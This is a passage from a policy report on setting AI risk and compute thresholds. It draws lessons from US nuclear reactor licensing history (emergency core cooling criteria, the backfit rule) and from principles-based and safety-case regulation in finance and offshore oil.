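with the model: 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 attacks a year

The model raises the expected number of attacks from one per century to one per decade, an increase of 0.09 per year. The table below shows the effect of changing one guess at a time.

| Guess | Attacks a year without the model | Attacks a year with the model | Added attacks a year |
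|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 100 attackers | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 10,000 attackers | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Chance with the model is 1 in 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Chance with the model is 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Chance without the model is 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.099 |

Lowering the estimated chance of success without the model makes little difference, because the model already accounts for most of the risk. The number of attackers and their chance of success with the model matter much more. With the low guesses for both, the model adds one attack in a thousand years, and with the high guesses it adds about ten a year. The developer is badly placed to narrow this range alone. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do, while governments have the intelligence on the number and capabilities of malicious actors.

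Now suppose the company will tolerate 0.02 added attacks a year. With 1,000 attackers, each one's chance of success can rise by at most 2 in 100,000, from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The capability threshold is therefore a tripling of an attacker's chance of success. The new model multiplies that chance by ten, so the company needs safeguards that remove about 78% of the added risk. If the actual number of attackers is 10,000, the threshold drops to a 20% increase, and if it is 100, the threshold rises to a 21-fold increase.

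No experiment could measure chances this small, so evaluators have to test parts of the task. Koessler and colleagues divide a biological attack into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of completing each stage, independently of the others. The chance of completing all five is 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or 1 in 100,000. A model that made one stage certain to succeed would raise the overall chance to 1 in 10,000. A model that raised every stage from 10% to about 16% would have the same effect, but none of those improvements would look very alarming in a test, and a capability threshold that covers only dramatic help with a single stage would miss them.

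Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage, since an assessor who sees only one stage cannot easily steer the total.

One reason to do the calculation, even with inputs this uncertain, is to keep thresholds consistent across different risks. Expected deaths can serve as a common unit, so a company could discover that its threshold for cyberattacks allows a hundred times as much harm as its threshold for biology. The comparison has to use absolute figures, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

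### Why 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> operations

The compute thresholds in the EU AI Act and the US executive order seem to reflect the models that existed in 2023 rather than any estimate of harm. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, then the most capable model, at roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> but about a fifth of the US threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, which would have applied mainly to the next generation of models.

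The EU imposes heavier duties than the US order did, even though its threshold is lower. Koessler and colleagues list the EU duties as testing the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and securing the model against theft. The US order mainly required companies to tell the government about their training plans, security and test results. It also had a much lower threshold, 10<sup>23</sup>, for models trained mostly on biological sequence data, presumably because a small specialised model could be dangerous in that field.

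For a standard language model, a developer can estimate the number of operations with a common approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) on 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of text it learns from) takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just over the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. With 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, reaching the threshold would take about a month.

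Koessler and colleagues think compute is too poor a proxy for risk to determine whether a model is acceptable. They would use it as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The threshold for this filter can be approximate, but it must keep picking out the right models, which becomes harder over time.

A fixed compute threshold can become outdated partly because developers learn to train models more efficiently. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every year, a model that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> in 2026. It would then fall well below the EU threshold, although it would be just as capable and dangerous.

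Developers also improve a model's results after training by letting it use more computation on each question, for example by working through a long chain of reasoning or by trying many solutions and keeping the best. A model just below a threshold might solve much harder problems this way, and the operations it uses to answer questions do not count towards either threshold.

The largest training runs keep growing. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites forecasts that developers could train models with 10,000 times GPT-4's computation by 2030. That would be around 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, or 2,000 times the US threshold. As large runs become more affordable, many unremarkable models will exceed the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, while some smaller, more efficient models that deserve attention may stay below it. Raising the threshold would exclude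 more of the unremarkable models but also miss more of the efficient ones.

Hastings-Woodhouse prefers "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in efficiency. If training has become eight times as efficient since 2023, a run of 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations counts as 10<sup>25</sup>. Companies have used the measure to decide when to test again. OpenAI's framework called for new evaluations at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. But unlike the number of operations, which can be counted, the efficiency gain has to be estimated, and developers and regulators could easily disagree about it. Lawmakers can also update the threshold itself, and the EU has given the European Commission the power to do so.

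### Who should set the limits

Each calculation above depends on someone choosing how much risk to accept, such as 0.1% rather than 1%, or 0.02 attacks a year rather than 0.2. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers are making this choice when it belongs to democratic bodies. They draw on Starr, who held that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. He saw it as a sign of an autocratic society when experts also decide what risk is acceptable.

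Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military AI, where they think talk of an arms race with China has become an excuse for lower standards. They also criticise AI companies' safety frameworks for not quantifying words like "catastrophe" or justifying their safety targets. They would like bodies that bring together civil society, legislatures and the judiciary to decide what society will tolerate, including how many deaths.

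Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge that no such body has done this yet, and they expect that it could take years or decades. In the meantime, companies accept some level of risk every time they release a model, whether or not they write it down. Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies, and conclude that "ideally regulators, but at least companies" should define risk thresholds. Lawmakers have set compute thresholds and defined catastrophe, but they have not set a numerical limit on its probability.

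This reply is a good reason for companies to publish their limits now, but it doesn't show that they should have the final say, particularly since many of the people who would bear the risk will never use the product.

Khlaaf and Myers West present nuclear power as the model to follow, and the NRC did consult the public before it adopted its goals. But the goals came decades after the first US power reactors, and engineers wrote the early drafts. Starr measured risk and also proposed limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million. Khlaaf and Myers West cite those figures as an example of a threshold from democratic deliberation, whereas the NRC's history lists them among several early proposals, including others from industry. Technologists can reasonably propose a limit if a public body then decides whether to adopt it, but an AI company that sets its own risk threshold usually makes both the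 proposal and the decision.

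## How US reactor criteria were written and changed during licensing

In US nuclear power, a public agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), made the final decision. But it wrote many of its criteria while already licensing plants, and it revised some after its own tests went badly. The 1954 law that required "adequate protection" also gave the AEC the potentially conflicting jobs of promoting and regulating nuclear power.

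### Licensing without settled criteria

A company that wanted to run a reactor needed a construction permit and, once the plant was nearly finished, an operating licence. At each stage, AEC engineers and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, judged the plant largely on its own merits.

This became difficult in the mid-1960s, when utilities suddenly began ordering many large reactors. The figures here come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1962*, part of a history that continues into the 1970s. Between 1963 and 1969, the AEC issued 38 construction permits for units larger than the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, although nobody had yet run a unit much above 200 megawatts. From 1965 to 1970, the regulatory staff grew by about 50% and its caseload by about 600%, so each employee had nearly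 five times as much work. The average permit took about a year in 1965 and more than 18 months by 1970.

A review panel looking for ways to speed up licensing recommended that the AEC publish general design criteria. The criteria went through three versions.

| Version | Number of criteria | Status | Comments received |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1965 | 27 | Draft for comment | 22 |
| July 1967 | 70 | Proposed guidance, used in the meantime | 21 |
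| February 1971 | 55 | Minimum requirements for most water-cooled plants | Invited after publication |

The first draft mostly described what the staff already looked for. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Proposed Amendment to 10 CFR 50* (1967), nobody who commented on the draft objected to having general criteria. Ten of the 22 comments came from companies or their trade association, the Atomic Industrial Forum, which sent a complete rewrite. Others came from national laboratories, the governor of New Jersey and Admiral Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme.

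The 1967 draft had the titles and clearer arrangement that commenters had asked for. Commenters had also asked the AEC to stop limiting the criteria to construction permits, and in 1971 it dropped those words from the document's title. Other requests conflicted, with some commenters wanting the criteria to state only objectives and others wanting more detail.

The AEC said that the 1967 draft only clarified existing requirements. Companies then designed plants around the draft while it was still changing. One owner later reported that its plant conformed to the "intent" of the proposed criteria, as understood when the company applied for its operating licence.

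The Atomic Energy Commission's 1971 *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* set minimum requirements, whereas the draft had offered guidance. A company could still depart from a criterion if it justified doing so. The commission also listed four safety problems for which it had not yet worked out specific requirements, including how much backup equipment a cooling system needed. It required applicants to address these problems anyway and told them to expect further revisions.

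### One criterion in 1967 and 1971

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the radioactive material in its fuel keeps decaying. If a large cooling pipe breaks and the water escapes, this heat can melt the core. The emergency core cooling system is meant to pump water back in before that happens.

Criterion 44 of the 1967 draft required "at least two" emergency core cooling systems, preferably based on different design principles. Each had to be able to cool the core by itself, and another criterion required each to keep working if one active component, such as a pump, failed. Criterion 35 of the 1971 version required one system, with suitable backup components, that would work despite a single failure. Both versions required "abundant" cooling and allowed only a negligible reaction between steam and the hot metal around the fuel.

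The second system matters most if the first has a flaw in its basic design. Suppose that a cooling system fails once in every 100 emergencies. If two systems fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 emergencies. Now suppose that a tenth of each system's failures come from a cause that disables both. Both then fail about once in 900 emergencies:

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011

Almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. A spare pump helps if the first one breaks, but not if steam keeps both pumps' water from reaching the core. This is a good reason to prefer two systems that work differently, but the 1971 criterion no longer mentioned that preference.

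The AEC relaxed the criterion by no longer requiring a second system, but it also made the criterion more binding. It said it had considered the 21 comments on the 1967 draft, along with changes in technology and licensing, but it did not say which of these led it to drop the second system. Companies' obvious interest in building one system instead of two does not show that they caused the change.

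### Growing reliance on emergency cooling

Until 1966, the AEC relied on the containment building as a last barrier that would hold even if the core melted. Larger reactors produced more decay heat, and engineers began to worry that molten fuel could break through the building. Preventing a meltdown therefore became much more important, but there was little experimental evidence that emergency cooling worked.

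The AEC set up a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with six members from industry and five from AEC-funded laboratories and institutes. According to Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), Ergen warned the advisory committee that this membership might make the report "too optimistic". The report, published in October 1967, acknowledged that a melted core might breach containment but concluded that existing emergency cooling systems were reliable enough to prevent a melt. Ergen and a minority of the members thought many of its conclusions were judgments rather than established facts, and considered writing a dissent before the others agreed to revisions.

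The AEC's staff also thought the test data were inadequate, but kept recommending permits because they considered the designs cautious and expected a research programme in Idaho to fill the gaps soon. Researchers there planned to start with small models and finish by breaking a pipe in a working 50-megawatt test reactor.

In 1967, that programme's managers expected to run the first tests with nuclear fuel in 1971, but by early 1970 the AEC expected them in late 1974. Walker blames the delay on poor management by the contractor, a redesign, strict quality standards and tight budgets. The AEC was also moving money to the fast breeder, a new type of reactor that can produce more fuel than it uses. The AEC's yearly spending on safety research for ordinary water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971.

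Reactor manufacturers were content with less research because they thought their designs were already safe. Theodore Rockwell, who chaired an industry task force on the subject, complained that the AEC was studying very unlikely accidents. The advisory committee wanted more research, with results before the plants under construction applied for operating licences. But the AEC struggled to justify the extra money, because the federal budget office asked why it needed so much safety research if it was already licensing reactors as safe.

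### The tests of 1970 and 1971

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four tests on a small model of a reactor. They heated a simulated core electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

The model had a core 9 inches long and a single cooling loop, whereas a real plant had a 144-inch core and two to four loops. In a real plant, water might have reached the core through an unbroken loop, so the tests did not show that emergency cooling would fail. They did show that the AEC's methods for predicting its performance could be badly wrong. One of the scientists said they felt fairly sure they could flood a core but could not put a number on the safety margin.

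Researchers at Oak Ridge also found problems with the cladding, the thin zirconium tubes that hold the fuel. Manufacturers had said that in an accident the tubes would swell by no more than 60% and would hold together below 2,700°F. The researchers found that swelling could exceed 100%, which might block the flow of water, and that cladding became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F or 35 minutes at 1,950°F.

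Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, told the advisory committee in March 1971 that his staff did not know what its position was. Five applications were ready for a decision and dozens more were waiting. Price appointed a task force under Stephen Hanauer, a former chairman of the advisory committee. Hanauer soon learned that eight of the twelve researchers supporting the Idaho programme were about to lose their jobs for lack of money, and that the test model's builders had taken it apart to make a better one.

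For months, the AEC kept the results from the public and from the congressional committee that oversaw it. Two committee members heard about the problem during a visit to Idaho, and the *Washington Post* put the story on its front page on 26 May 1971.

### The interim criteria

On 29 June 1971, within months of the tests, the AEC published four interim criteria for emergency cooling, which took effect immediately. One limited the calculated cladding temperature to 2,300°F, well below the 2,700°F that the manufacturers had defended. Some plants would have to run at lower power to meet this limit.

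But the AEC made the decision before Hanauer's task force had finished its work, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historians conclude that it acted hastily to protect public confidence and avoid licensing delays. The Union of Concerned Scientists called the interim criteria "operationally vague and meaningless". Scientists at the AEC's own laboratories had some of the same doubts but expressed them less harshly.

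The AEC continued to license plants under the interim criteria. In 1973, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth sought an injunction against the operation of twenty of these plants. They argued that the AEC had broken its duty to license only plants that would provide adequate protection (Environmental Law Reporter, *Injunction Sought Against Operation of Twenty Nuclear Power Plants*, 1973). The AEC refused to shut the plants down or reduce their power, and a federal appeals court upheld that refusal in May 1975. The plaintiffs had also argued that the interim criteria conflicted with the general design criteria. The court answered that the AEC had issued the two sets "almost contemporaneously" and that both aimed at "abundant emergency core cooling" (Environmental Law Reporter, *Nader v. NRC*, 1975).

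The court's answer shows how much a broad criterion can leave undecided. "Abundant" cooling was compatible with a limit of 2,300°F and later with a lower one.

### The public hearings

The AEC hoped to settle the dispute for all plants at once, so that opponents could not raise it again in every licensing case. It opened a public hearing on 27 January 1972, which ended on 25 July 1973 after about six months of sessions.

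According to Ford and Kendall (1974), who took part as critics, a board of AEC employees heard evidence from the AEC's regulatory staff, the four US reactor manufacturers, a consortium of eighteen utilities, and an alliance of sixty citizens' groups. The Union of Concerned Scientists did the alliance's technical work. The citizens' groups could cross-examine the AEC's witnesses, and they obtained internal documents. They also put written questions to the advisory committee, whose chairman swore to its answers in October 1972.

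Many of the most damaging statements came from the AEC's own experts. Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar of its regulatory staff had written in June 1971 that nobody could predict how emergency cooling would perform well enough to provide a clear basis for licensing. Philip Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge scientist who studied cladding, testified that many other specialists shared his doubts about the interim criteria. In testimony reproduced in *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019), Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists said he had been surprised to find laboratory staff whose reactions were "so close to ours".

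Other experts were less worried. Leeper (1973), writing in *Physics Today* during the dispute, argued that computer simulations, checked against a variety of experiments, gave assurance that emergency cooling would work adequately. Later results supported him to some extent. When researchers in Idaho finally tested a reactor with nuclear fuel in December 1978, the emergency water arrived and the core stayed cooler than they had predicted.

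The critics could still have been right in 1972, because the AEC was licensing plants before it had that result. If the AEC had reviewed the interim criteria in private, outsiders would have had difficulty learning how many of its specialists had doubts. But the hearing took a long time, and reactors ran under the disputed criteria throughout.

### What the final limits protect against

In December 1973, the AEC announced its final rule, which became section 50.46 of its regulations. The rule set five conditions that a plant's calculations for a loss-of-coolant accident had to meet.

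| Condition | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Cladding stays at or below 2,200°F | Brittle metal and a runaway reaction with steam |
| Oxidation uses up no more than 17% of the cladding's thickness | Cladding that shatters when cold water hits it |
| The reaction makes no more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted | A hydrogen fire or explosion |
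| The core keeps a shape that water can cool | Blocked channels and a heap of broken fuel |
| Cooling continues for as long as necessary | Melting later on from decay heat |

The first three conditions all concern the same reaction. Hot zirconium takes oxygen from steam, releasing hydrogen and more heat:

Zr + 2H<sub>2</sub>O → ZrO<sub>2</sub> + 2H<sub>2</sub> + heat

The extra heat speeds up the reaction, so above some temperature the cladding may heat itself faster than the water can cool it. Oxygen also makes the cladding brittle. If emergency water then hits it, the sudden cooling can shatter it. The fuel can then collapse, and water may no longer flow through the core.

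At a steady temperature, the formula that the AEC required for this reaction can be written as:

(thickness of metal consumed)<sup>2</sup> = constant × time × e<sup>−22,900/T</sup>

T is the temperature in kelvins. At 2,300°F, the right-hand side grows about 75% faster than at 2,200°F. A tube wall 0.57 millimetres thick that oxidises only on the outside reaches the 17% limit in about eleven minutes at 2,200°F and about six at 2,300°F.

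The AEC lowered the temperature limit in addition to limiting oxidation because of tests in which Oak Ridge researchers crushed rings cut from oxidised cladding. Rings heated to about 2,400°F were much more brittle than rings that had stayed at or below 2,200°F, even when a similar share of the metal had oxidised, because more oxygen had dissolved into the metal that still looked sound. An oxidation limit alone could have dealt with the thinning caused by the faster reaction at 2,300°F, but not with this extra brittleness. The 17% oxidation limit was reliable only up to about 2,200°F, so it had to be combined with the temperature limit.

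In two and a half years, the AEC had replaced a limit it had chosen quickly with one that was 100°F lower and better explained. A plant with a calculated peak of 2,280°F had met the interim limit, but its owner now had to reduce power, improve the cooling system or do a better calculation.

### Realistic calculations after 1988

Nobody can test these limits by causing an accident at a working plant, so checking them depends on calculation. The 1973 rule required deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as 20% more decay heat than the standard estimate of the time. This was sensible when the evidence was poor, but after another decade of experiments, including those in the Idaho reactor, the NRC concluded that the required calculations often greatly overstated the temperature.

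In 1988, the NRC began to allow a realistic calculation instead, if the company also estimated the calculation's uncertainty. The company had to show a high probability that the plant would stay within the limits, and the NRC's guidance treated 95% as acceptable. Companies could still use the old method.

One common way to show this is to run the computer model many times, choosing the uncertain inputs at random each time. If 5% of possible outcomes were hotter than some temperature, the chance that 59 independent runs would all miss them is:

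0.95<sup>59</sup> ≈ 0.048

An analyst who does 59 runs can therefore be about 95% confident that the hottest run is at least as hot as 95% of possible outcomes. If that run stays below 2,200°F, the plant meets the temperature limit. This method only accounts for uncertainties that the analyst has put into the model, so it would not have revealed the blocked water in 1970 if nobody had thought of that possibility.

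For example, a plant's calculated peak temperature might be 2,190°F under the old method, only 10°F below the 2,200°F limit, so its owner could hardly raise the power. A realistic calculation for the same plant might give a most likely peak of 1,600°F, with a 95% chance of staying below 1,900°F. The owner would then have 300°F of room under the same limit and might be able to run the reactor at higher power.

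In the terms used for AI, the NRC kept the threshold and changed the evaluation criterion. This relaxed the requirements in practice, because plants could do things that the old calculation would have ruled out, but a comparison of the 1973 and 1988 temperature limits alone would not show it. The change is easier to defend than many relaxations because the evidence had improved first and the NRC consulted the public before changing the rule.

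### The backfit rule

When a criterion becomes stricter, the regulator has to decide whether to apply it to plants that already have a licence. Changing a finished reactor is expensive, and its owner built it to satisfy the criteria of the time. In 1970 the AEC adopted a rule on such changes, known as backfits, but the rule had little effect. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC imposed many new requirements, and utilities complained that it had not shown all of them to be worthwhile.

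The NRC adopted a much stronger version in 1985, as section 50.109 of its regulations. A backfit can be a change to equipment, design, procedures or organisation that results from a new rule, or from a new staff interpretation of an old rule. Including interpretations matters a great deal because otherwise the staff could change what a plant had to do without changing the regulations.

Under the rule, the NRC has to analyse a proposed backfit and show two things:

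- The change would substantially increase the overall protection of public health and safety or of national security.
- That increase would justify the direct and indirect costs.

The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the rule in court, arguing that the NRC could not make adequate protection depend on cost. In August 1987, the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the NRC may not consider costs when it decides what adequate protection requires, but said it may consider them when it asks for more protection. The court struck down the 1985 rule because its wording did not make this distinction clear.

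The NRC reissued the rule in 1988 with clearer exceptions, and the same court upheld it the next year. A change does not have to pass the two tests if it is necessary for adequate protection, redefines what counts as adequate, or brings a plant into compliance with requirements that already apply.

#### A hypothetical backfit

Suppose that the NRC is considering a $20 million change to the cooling system of one plant. Analysts estimate that the change would reduce the yearly chance of a severe accident by 5 in 100,000, that such an accident would expose the public to 2 million person-rem, and that the plant will run for another 20 years. A person-rem is a unit of collective radiation dose, so one rem to each of 1,000 people is 1,000 person-rem. The change would avert:

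5/100,000 × 20 × 2,000,000 = 2,000 person-rem

In 2022, the NRC published a value of $5,200 per person-rem, in 2014 dollars. It multiplied a value of about $9 million for preventing one death by a risk of death from cancer of about 5.8 in 10,000 per rem. The benefit is therefore:

2,000 × $5,200 = $10.4 million

By this measure, the change costs almost twice as much as it is worth, so it fails the cost test even if the increase in safety is substantial. It would have to avert about 3,850 person-rem to break even. A full analysis would also count other benefits, such as avoided property damage, which could change the answer, and would discount benefits many years ahead.

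The result also depends on the dollar value assigned to each person-rem of radiation exposure avoided, which the NRC has revised. The NRC used $1,000 until 1995 and then $2,000. At $2,000, the same change would have been worth only $4 million. Part of the increase reflects inflation, but a higher value still makes new safety requirements easier to justify under the same backfit rule.

If the NRC decides that the plant needs the change to provide adequate protection, the $20 million no longer matters. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC used this exception to order US plants to prepare for a long loss of power and cooling, with portable equipment such as pumps and generators.

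#### Tightening and relaxing

The backfit rule applies when the NRC imposes something new. The NRC does not have to show that the benefits justify the costs when a utility takes up an optional relaxation, such as the realistic calculations allowed in 1988. Criteria for plants that already have a licence are therefore harder to tighten than to relax, except where the change is needed for adequate protection.

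There is a fair case for such a rule. Owners need some assurance that they can plan around a licence, money spent on a minor improvement can't be spent on a more important one, and the regulator has to explain each new demand. But the rule works best if the original criteria were roughly right. The AEC licensed its first large reactors when it had little evidence about emergency cooling. A strict cost test in 1971 would have required it to estimate the benefit of a lower temperature limit using the same uncertain models that had just failed to predict the Idaho results.

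## The move from detailed rules to general principles

US requirements for emergency cooling had three levels of detail. Under the 1954 law a reactor had to provide "adequate protection", under the general design criteria it had to have "abundant" cooling, and under the 1973 rule its cladding had to stay below 2,200°F. Only the temperature limit was specific enough for a company to know what its calculation had to show. In several industries, regulators have since moved towards broad requirements, leaving companies to work out the details and prove that they have done enough.

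### The cost of deciding early

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice partly as a question of when someone works out what the law requires. The authority does this before anyone acts if it writes a prescriptive rule, but leaves it to whoever later judges the case if it writes a "standard", his term for something close to a principle-level criterion. Rules usually cost more to write because the authority has to do its research in advance, while standards usually cost more to use because each company has to guess what they require and someone has to judge each case.

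Suppose that a detailed rule for testing AI models costs $10 million to write and a general criterion costs $1 million. Assessing one model then costs the company and the regulator $0.2 million between them under the rule and $1 million under the criterion. For n models, the totals in millions of dollars are:

rule: 10 + 0.2n

general criterion: 1 + n

The rule is cheaper than the criterion from the twelfth model onwards. If five models a year need assessing and the rule is out of date after two years, it covers only ten models and costs more than the criterion. If it lasts five years, it covers 25 models and saves $11 million. Detailed rules are therefore a better investment where the same situation keeps coming up and the right answer stays the same.

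Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow the law if they can find out beforehand, at little cost, what it requires, which favours rules. A company that has to guess what "adequate safeguards" means may do too little, or spend heavily on something the regulator never wanted.

Kaplow also distinguished the timing of a decision from its complexity. A compute threshold is a simple rule, so it covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. Lawmakers could instead write a more complicated rule in advance, with different limits for different kinds of model, so the crudeness of a particular rule is not enough reason to leave everything to later judgment.

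The arithmetic above assumes that the regulator knows what compliance costs. Often only the company knows, and a general criterion gives it more room to exploit that knowledge. The company can build the model first and then claim that stronger safeguards would be ruinously expensive, much as people on the flood plain could build houses and wait for levees.

### One requirement at three levels

A regulator could write a requirement for Heron, the invented model, in any of these ways:

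| Level of detail | Requirement |
|---|---|
| General | The developer must keep the risk that its model helps someone make a biological weapon acceptably low. |
| Intermediate | Before release, the developer must test whether the model gives novices substantial help in making a known biological weapon. If it does, the developer must show that its safeguards withstand skilled attempts to get round them. |
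| Detailed | Before release, the developer must give the model a specified exam of 200 questions. If it scores above 60%, a filter must block at least 99% of 5,000 specified dangerous requests. |

Heron scored 72%, so under the detailed version its filter may let through at most 50 of the 5,000 requests. Suppose it lets through 20. Heron passes, and anyone with the list can confirm it. A researcher then discovers that the filter misses almost every request written in Welsh. Heron still complies with the detailed version, although it plainly fails the intermediate one. Under the general version, the developer might argue that few attackers would think to use Welsh, and the regulator would have to decide whether that makes the risk "acceptably low".

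A regulator could combine detailed rules with general principles by requiring the developer both to pass a specified test and to keep the risk acceptably low. The test would provide some certainty, and the general duty would cover whatever the test missed.

### Regulating results or plans

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three approaches by the stage of a company's work at which the regulator intervenes. Technology-based regulation specifies equipment or methods. Performance-based regulation specifies a result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. Management-based regulation requires the company to study its own hazards and plan how to control them, and often to follow the plan.

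Specifying technology works reasonably well when companies are alike and their methods change slowly, because one good solution suits them all. Specifying results works when the regulator can measure them cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer think the case for regulating management is strongest when companies differ and results are hard to measure, because companies know more than the regulator about their own operations.

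AI developers mostly fall into that last group, because their methods change within months and nobody can measure a small chance of catastrophe by waiting to see whether one happens. Their safety frameworks are plans of this kind.

Food safety is an older example. US inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996, the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to analyse each stage of processing, identify the points where they could control a hazard, set a limit for each point, and keep records of monitoring and corrections. Plants choose their own limits without prior approval, but inspectors can read the plans and records and take samples, and a plant that ships contaminated food can be in violation regardless of its plan.

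Massachusetts requires companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less of them. A state-authorised planner must certify the plan, but the company doesn't have to carry it out. The plans are confidential, so neighbours cannot put pressure on a company that ignores its plan.

In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a company first decides whether to plan and then, once it knows what the plan would cost, whether to carry it out. Suppose a developer finds that its planned safeguards would cost $5 million more than it would gain from them. If it cares only about money, it will follow the plan only if the expected penalty for not doing so exceeds $5 million. California's SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation, so a single fine would not be enough, although bad publicity or repeated violations might be. A developer that expects to be held to its plan also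 has a reason not to look too hard for expensive problems. The regulator therefore has to check the planning as well as the follow-through, but Coglianese and Lazer warn that it is often unclear what counts as good management.

### Principles in British financial regulation

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) was the best-known regulator to promote general principles. Its eleven principles included integrity, reasonable care and fair treatment of customers. According to *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008), the FSA argued that detailed rules had failed to stop firms from selling people unsuitable products. It also argued that principles would last longer in a changing market, make sense to senior managers and discourage firms from following the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

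The move also had commercial and political motives. London was competing with New York for business, and politicians used the approach as a selling point. An earlier set of ten principles, issued in 1992, had helped the FSA's predecessor win a power struggle with the industry's self-regulatory bodies.

Black separates what is in the rulebook from what the regulator does. Comparing only the rulebooks would give the wrong picture of both the FSA and British Columbia's securities regulator. The FSA kept several thousand pages of rules and guidance alongside its principles. In British Columbia, a principles-based law never came into force, but the regulator applied its existing detailed rules more flexibly.

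She also describes ways the approach can defeat itself. Principles give companies freedom to innovate, but a company that can't tell what the regulator will accept may stick to whatever seems safest. Principles also leave much of the work to companies' own compliance departments, which research suggests are often poorly developed. And while principles can help build trust between a regulator and an industry, they only work if some trust already exists.

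The financial crisis badly damaged the reputation of principles-based regulation. As Black (2010) recounts in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, the FSA relaunched itself as an "outcomes-focused" regulator and told its supervisors to be more intrusive and to anticipate the effects of firms' actions. The eleven principles stayed in place. Detailed rules had not done particularly well either, so the crisis is weak evidence for preferring them. It is stronger evidence that a regulator should not rely on firms to interpret broad duties without close supervision.

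But if a regulator punishes every wrong interpretation, Black expects companies to demand exact instructions until the principles have turned back into detailed rules. The FSA addressed this partly by confirming guidance written by industry. A firm that followed the guidance could use it as a defence, but a firm that did something else had not automatically broken the rules. An AI regulator could treat Heron's exam the same way, as one accepted method among several.

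### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped through the poorly sealed opening and exploded. The fires that followed killed 167 people. Two connected platforms kept producing after the first explosion, and their oil helped feed the fire.

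Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in November 1990. A government inspector had visited the platform in June 1988 without discovering how badly its work permit system was operating, and Cullen considered the inspection superficial. He also thought that the existing regulations, which often specified particular equipment, did too little to make companies think about a platform's hazards as a whole. The platform had the required fire pumps that night, but nobody was able to start them.

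Cullen recommended that the operator of each platform submit a safety case to the regulator. The safety case had to show that the operator had identified and controlled the major hazards, that its management system was adequate, and that workers would have a temporary refuge and a way to escape. He also recommended moving responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which oversaw oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. The government adopted both recommendations, and from the mid-1990s a platform could not operate unless the regulator had accepted its safety case.

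The change gave operators more freedom to choose their methods, but they still had to meet a limit on risk. The Health and Safety Executive generally treats a worker's risk of death as intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 1,000 a year. On a platform with 200 workers, that is an average of one death every five years. Below the limit, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

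No accident on a British platform has killed nearly as many people since. That is encouraging, but disasters on this scale were also rare before 1988, and the industry changed in many other ways after Piper Alpha.

### The Nimrod review

A safety case can be worthless if nobody wants to find anything wrong. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely leaked onto a very hot air duct. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, covered the danger of a fire in that part of the aircraft and rated it improbable.

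Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led an independent review, reported in 2009 that the Nimrod safety case was full of errors. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared most of it and presented its work as finished with roughly 40% of the hazards still open and 30% unclassified. Neither the Ministry of Defence team that received the work nor its independent adviser, QinetiQ, dealt with the gaps properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that people had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that assumption. NASA's engineers had similarly been reassured by shuttle flights that returned safely despite damaged O-rings.

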